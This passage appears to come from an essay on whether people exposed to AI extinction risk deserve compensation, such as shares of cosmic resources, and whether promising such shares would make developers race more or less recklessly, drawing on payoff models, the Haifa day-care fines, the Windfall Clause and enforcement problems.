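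Identifiable people are responsible for AI risk, unlike the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and Ord thinks natural extinction risk cannot have been much above 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, past generations together would have borne a hazard of 0.2, about twice that of the AI generation. Requiring that somebody imposed the risk excludes claims based on natural risk, but not the grandmother's, because two heads of government and a few dozen advisers made most of the important decisions in 1962. They are easier to name than the investors, chip makers and customers behind AI. Most are dead, but the United States still exists, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's foreign debts.

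Another difference is that the same event creates both the danger to living people and the reward, whereas the missile crisis did not bring the stars within reach. But a mine owner might have one crew that tunnels through unstable rock for a year and finds nothing, and a second that faces the same danger and strikes gold. If he owes his crews compensation for endangering them without their consent, the first crew's claim is as good as the second's, and he can use the gold to pay both.

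The second crew has a better argument if fairness means that those who bear a venture's risks should share in its gains. Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks lends some support to this principle. The AI generation could then claim part of what AI brings, and the Cold War generation could claim part of whatever nuclear deterrence brought, which may be very little. This is the most promising way to distinguish the two generations' claims. But the principle would give the same kind of claim to any later generation that takes new risks to reach more stars, so the living could not use it to justify taking everything first.

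The people who bear AI risk can still receive something if they survive. So can more than 800 million people who were alive in October 1962, including the grandmother if she has reached 71. Later generations could also receive a share, as long as earlier ones had not given away all the stars. Releasing space in stages, as *AI 2040* discusses, would leave some for them.

### What happens to the claims of the dead

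Suppose the grandmother had a brother who slept in the next room in 1962 and died in 1990. They faced the same danger, but only she can collect compensation. If compensation is supposed to leave a person no worse off, there is good reason not to pay the brother, because nothing can now improve his life. That doesn't mean his share belongs to somebody else. If an employer owes two workers $1,000 each and one dies before payday, the other is still owed only $1,000.

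James Bedford, an American psychologist, lived through the 1962 missile crisis, and enthusiasts froze his body when he died in 1967. Bostrom and colleagues mention cryonics among the ways in which people now alive might reach astronomical lifespans. If it worked for Bedford, he could be compensated for the risk he bore in 1962. It would be strange if he had a valid claim all along while the brother lost his at burial. Whether people can be compensated affects whether compensating them does any good, but not whether they bore the risk, so it is mostly a reason of convenience for favouring the living.

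The brother's claim might pass to his heirs, depending on what kind of claim it is. A dead worker's unpaid wages go to his estate, but in many countries nobody can sue over a libel once its victim is dead. If the brother was due money for an expected loss, his claim resembles a claim to unpaid wages, since he could have spent the money or left it to his children, but if he was due only an acknowledgement of an insult, it is more like a libel claim.

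Congress took a middle course in 1988, when it approved $20,000 for each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. If someone died after the law took effect, the money could go to a spouse, children or parents, but families of people who had died earlier received nothing. Relatives could therefore inherit the promised payment but not a claim arising from the internment itself. A treaty that promised stars to living people could use the same rule.

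Almost everyone born since 1962 descends from people who were alive then, so inheritance would pass most of the Cold War generation's share to the living and their descendants, but unevenly. An only child would inherit more than someone with nine siblings, and people without children would have no direct descendants to inherit their shares. After a few generations, a person's share would depend more on her family tree than on the danger anyone had faced.

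The brother's share could also go toward something he would have wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some of a person's interests survive her death, and most people in 1962 presumably wanted their families to outlive them. A fund to prevent later catastrophes would serve that interest without anyone tracing heirs. It would protect the girl along with everyone else but not give her a galaxy.

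### A child and a ninety-year-old

The same questions arise among people alive during the transition. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone on a single day, every living person faces the same risk but stands to lose a different number of years. A ten-year-old with 65 years ahead of her loses 6.5 years on average, while a ninety-year-old with four years left loses less than five months. Compensating people for expected years lost would give the child about 16 times as much as the ninety-year-old.

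Many people would dislike such a rule. After protests from older Americans in 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped an analysis that had valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger people. If the alternative is a safe transition with medicine that stops ageing, both older and younger people could lose more than a thousand years of life, and the gap between their losses almost disappears.

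Bostrom and colleagues observe that someone who puts little weight on distant years might want to postpone superintelligence until she is close to death. She would protect her remaining healthy years and take the gamble only when she had little to lose. Among people with that attitude, the young would have more reason than the old to complain about an early launch.

A child born near the end of the dangerous period bears less risk than someone who lives through all of it. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, a baby born with one year to go faces about 1%, the same risk the earlier division assigned to the grandmother's generation. Someone who gives the baby a full share for being alive during the transition cannot deny the grandmother a full share on the ground that a 1% risk is too small. Equal shares for everyone alive may still be sensible because they are simple and avoid ranking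 lives, but those reasons don't depend on how much risk each person bore.

### Animals and sentient AI systems

Bostrom and colleagues say that the group to compensate includes "at least" all humans alive at the transition, so it could also include others. Animals never consent to anything people build, and many would die if an AI consumed the planet's surface. A virus that killed only humans might spare wild animals, but farm animals would starve in their sheds.

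There are over 25 billion chickens, more than three for every human. If every chicken and every person had an equal claim, chickens would receive about three-quarters of the resources. But a chicken raised for meat typically lives only about six weeks, often in conditions so bad that dying earlier might not be a loss to her. An elephant with forty years ahead of her has much more at stake. Neither could use a galaxy, but the elephant could benefit from a protected forest and the chicken from better living conditions.

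Treating animals well would take few resources. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mainly about what human consumers want and only a little about animals. While the society is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the society is rich enough, even this slight concern for animals leads the planner to discourage it. The argument rests on generosity, so it would apply even if AI had never threatened the animals.

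If an AI system is *sentient*, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, human extinction might not endanger it, since the AI that killed everyone could keep other systems running. But its developers might expose it to other dangers, such as deletion or retraining that destroys what it cares about. Identifiable people would then have put it at risk during the project that produced the wealth. If the company had kept a copy, someone could switch it back on centuries later and compensate it, which nobody can do for the grandmother's brother.

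## Whether promised compensation would license greater risk

A share of cosmic resources can compensate people for bearing extinction risk only if someone promises it while they are still in danger. That promise could also change how great the danger is. A company that expects survivors to be rich may feel freer to risk everyone's lives. But a guaranteed share for everyone might also give companies and governments less reason to race, which would make the transition safer.

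### How a promise could raise the risk

Promising compensation could weaken the restraint of the people who impose the risk. Suppose governments sign a treaty that gives everyone alive an equal share of the reachable stars if the transition goes well. A chief executive who had been uneasy about endangering strangers might now feel that those strangers were being compensated, and launch sooner.

Promised compensation could also weaken public resistance. A voter who had wanted a ban would now have to give up her share to support one, and a company could win her over without making its system any safer.

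Officials and courts might even treat people who were promised compensation as having consented to the risk. American courts once reasoned this way about wages. Nicholas Farwell, a railway engineer in Massachusetts, lost his right hand after a co-worker left a switch in the wrong position. In 1842 the state's highest court held that the railway owed him nothing, because he had accepted the ordinary dangers of the job and the law presumed that his wages already compensated him for them. The ruling gave the railway less reason to hire careful switchmen. Unlike Farwell, who chose his job, the girl has not chosen her risk, but a government could still say that her share already compensates her for it.

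### A developer's choice between two paths

Suppose a developer can take a fast path to advanced AI, with a 20% risk of extinction and a private gain of 100 units if people survive, or a slow path, with a 5% risk and a gain of 70. The expected gains are 80 and 66.5 units, so a developer that cares only about its own gain chooses the fast path. That choice raises its expected gain by 13.5 units and everyone's risk by 15 percentage points, which means about 1.2 billion more expected deaths.

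The table shows what each path is worth to the developer under different ways of paying compensation. The developer pays the two charges in advance.

| Source of the compensation | Fast path | Slow path | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 66.5 | Fast |
| Unowned cosmic resources | 80 | 66.5 | Fast |
| Half of the developer's gain | 40 | 33.25 | Fast |
| A flat charge of 30 | 50 | 36.5 | Fast |
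| A charge of 2 per percentage point of risk | 40 | 56.5 | Slow |

Promising stars that nobody owns takes nothing from the developer, so it doesn't change the developer's choice. Taking half of its gain or charging a flat fee makes the developer poorer, but the fast path is still its better option. Only a charge that rises with the risk makes the fast path the worse option. In this example, the charge must exceed 0.9 units per percentage point of risk, or 1.2 if the developer pays only when people survive. Weil's liability proposal is an attempt to impose such a charge.

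A free promise can also increase the risk. Suppose the chief executive dislikes endangering strangers, and her discomfort lowers a path's value to her by 1 unit per percentage point of risk. The fast path is then worth 60 to her and the slow path 61.5, so she goes slowly. If the promise of stars halves her discomfort, the values become 70 and 64, and she goes fast.

Public resistance works the same way. If governments have a 25% chance of blocking the fast path, its value to a purely selfish developer falls to 60. If the promise makes voters more relaxed and the chance drops to 10%, the value is 72, and the developer prefers the fast path again. If a court cancels the charge of 2 because the promised stars count as consent, the fast path is again worth 80 to the developer, against 66.5 for the alternative.

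### Fines at Israeli day-care centres

The best-known evidence on whether paying makes people less restrained comes from parents who were late to collect their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving more than ten minutes late. The money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had to stay late.

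The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine and 16 while it was in force. In the four weeks after the centres dropped the fine, the average was almost 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often. The fine led them to believe that they would face nothing worse than a small payment, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. The article's title suggests another explanation, that parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

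The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, a blog post, quotes his complaint that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres with some changes he had suggested, and the managers agreed to take his calls. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after the fine ended. But respondents to a later online survey said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. The survey weakens the finding but does not refute it, because people may not behave as they say they will.

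Promised compensation might embolden AI developers less than the fine emboldened these parents, because the parents saw the teacher every day, while a developer will never meet the girl and so may have less guilt to lose. But the parents' lateness was a small, familiar nuisance, while developers do not know what governments would do to a company that was endangering everyone. Learning that the penalty was only a modest payment could embolden them. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine would have kept parents from coming late, and a large charge would probably deter developers too. A fund worth $9 per living person, like the one Anthropic has planned, would be a very low price for extinction risk if people came to regard it as one.

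### Money for a nuclear waste site

Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying people undermines their sense of civic duty, so that paying for blood, for example, makes donors less willing to give it. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that payment would add to people's other motives. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested these views by asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes.

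According to *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog summary of the research, 50.8% of the 305 residents in one survey were willing to accept the site without payment, but only 24.6% were when the question included compensation. In a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount offered made no difference.

The people who would have borne the danger became more opposed to it when they were offered payment, which is evidence against the fear that payment buys off resistance. A resident who sees the site as her share of a national burden may accept it, but if she is offered money, she may ask whether the amount is enough or feel bribed.

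The result probably transfers poorly to AI. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, so hosting it could feel like a civic duty. Few people feel any duty to bear extinction risk, and only 5% favoured the status quo in the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, so there is little goodwill for payment to reduce. The payment offered for AI risk would also be far larger. Even where people feel a duty, payment does not always backfire, since lotteries have increased blood donations.

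The Swiss case suggests that the wording of an offer matters. A company that wanted to soften opposition might do better to talk about sharing prosperity, as OpenAI did in 2026, than to offer people money to accept a risk of death.

### The Windfall Clause

Sharing the gains could also reduce the risk. The most developed proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). A company that signed the clause would owe large donations only once its profits passed a threshold, for example 1% of the world's economic output, which is now about $1.15 trillion a year. If a company gave away half of that, each living person's share would be about $70 a year, though the profits from a successful AI transition could be many times larger.

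O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality, not to compensate people for extinction risk. They expect companies to sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is still unlikely, and because it improves their relations with employees, customers, citizens and governments. By improving those relations, the promise could also weaken public resistance.

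The clause might make AI development safer, because falling behind would be less frightening if the losers of the race were sure of a good share. Bostrom and colleagues fear that racing developers will do less safety research, refuse to wait while someone tests their control methods, and avoid methods that use a lot of computing power. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

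### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out this effect in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding the clause to an earlier model of an AI race. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety slows a company down, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. *Enmity* measures how bad it is for a company when a rival wins, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

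If everyone knows each company's capabilities, a leader with a lead of *d* chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, where *e* is the enmity, or full safety if *d* is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader were more careful, the runner-up would be tempted to overtake it. When the leader's safety is 0.25, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to win. That would give it a 5% chance of the prize, which is worth no more to it than losing, because losing gives it a 25% chance of a fifth of the prize's value.

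Now suppose the companies promise to donate a fraction *t* of the prize, and that each regards a donation as *g* times as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies their enmity by

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *tg*).

If *g* is 0.4 and they promise half the prize, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster from 75% to 60%. If they promise five-sixths, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can choose full safety.

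A proportional payment had no effect in the case of the single developer with two paths, but it helps here because the losers gain from it too. If the losers don't care where the money goes, *g* is 1 and the clause has no effect on safety, however much the companies promise. Giving stars to the girl therefore slows the race only if the competitors care about people like her or about their own equal shares. A rival who mainly wants a long and comfortable life could get it from an equal share, but one who wants to decide what happens to the universe would still race.

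Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should bind a company only once all its competitors have signed, so that nobody gives up an advantage alone. They also find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far a shared prize could keep companies from developing AI too fast. They rush partly because they compete for commercial leadership, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

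Ending the contest alone would close more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%. It would close less of the gap if each company had already been made to bear all the danger it adds. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes could be made, ending the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% when the chance of catastrophe is 25%. A shared prize and a charge for risk therefore address different causes of the gap, both of them large.

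These figures describe an invented scenario. Even the 69-month rule counts only what the companies could lose, and a rule that also counted the girl's life might be stricter. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

### What a guaranteed share does to voters

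A promise could also change what the public wants. Suppose the rest of a voter's life is worth 6 units to her and she expects nothing from AI. A transition with a 20% extinction risk lowers her expected value to 4.8, and one with a 5% risk lowers it to 5.7, so she would rather have neither. If a guaranteed share would add 4 units to her life, the two transitions would be worth 8 and 9.5. She now supports building advanced AI, but she also cares more about building it safely, because she has more to lose.

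The promise of compensation weakens people's resistance to building advanced AI but strengthens their demand that it be built more slowly. This makes extinction more likely if a ban is realistic, but less likely if someone will build advanced AI regardless of what these people want. An elderly voter might still prefer faster development, as Bostrom's work on timing suggests.

The *AI 2040* supplement argues for settling the division of space early, to stop people from competing for position. That argument also depends on whether people believe the settlement will last.

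### Who could enforce the promise

Today a court can make a company keep a contract because the state is stronger than the company. Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why this might change. Agreements could break down during such rapid upheaval. The first developer of superintelligence might become powerful enough to determine the whole future. Automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without public support, so people whose shares never arrived might be unable to do anything about it.

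Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. They find that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, but this finding applies to companies that are still racing. A company that has already won gains no safety by paying. If its rivals think a promise of five-sixths of the prize has only a 50% chance of being kept, the risk of disaster in the earlier example rises from zero to about 64%.

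Doubt also lowers the promise's value to the people at risk, and promising more galaxies does little to make up for it. To accept a 10% extinction risk, an American with logarithmic utility would need 1.9 times her present consumption if she were certain to get it. With an even chance she would need 3.8 times, and with a 1 in 10 chance nearly 800 times. With a relative risk aversion of 2, no promise is large enough unless its chance of being kept is above two-thirds.

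The most harmful promise would be one that voters believe but developers do not expect to keep. Voters would stop resisting, developers would continue to race, and nobody would be compensated.

Some payments don't depend on anyone's good faith after the transition. A company could transfer shares now to a trust it does not control, with everyone alive as a beneficiary. The company would then have to seize the shares back to break its word, and the trust could pay people who will not live to see the transition. A trust can't hold galaxies, but governments could agree on rules for space while they still need one another's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues also think that more reliable ways of making commitments may become possible, which would help those in power bind themselves if they wanted to.

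### Paying in addition to reducing the risk

The most direct safeguard is to require developers to reduce the risk as well as pay compensation. A regulator would forbid the fast path, and the developer would then pay for the 5% risk that remained on the slow one. Employers in many countries already insure their workers against injury and must also follow safety rules. Paying the premiums does not allow an employer to take the guard off a saw.

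The duty needs a limit, since removing all risk could mean never building anything. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that an employer may leave a danger in place only if the sacrifice needed to remove it would be grossly disproportionate to the added safety. The fast path would fail that test, because the developer could avoid 1.2 billion expected deaths by giving up 13.5 units. Whether the slow path would pass depends on how much the developer would have to give up to make it safer.

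On Frick's and Hansson's views, compensation can help to justify the risk that remains, and in that sense the promise should license some risk, but not the other 15 percentage points, which the developer could avoid.

Developers' payments should rise with the risk they impose, without raising the compensation people receive. Suppose the girl's life is worth 6 units, and she would get 8 more for surviving a fast path with a 20% risk but only 2 more for surviving a slow path with a 5% risk. Her expected value would be 11.2 on the fast path and 7.6 on the slow one, so she would have a reason to prefer the riskier path. With a fixed share of 4, she prefers the slow path, and the rest of the developer's payment can go to safety research.

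A treaty could also state that people who accept a share keep their rights to sue, to protest and to vote for a ban. That would make it harder for courts to repeat the reasoning in Farwell's case. If heirs inherited the shares of people who die during a delay, an 80-year-old could vote for ten more years of caution without her family losing her share.
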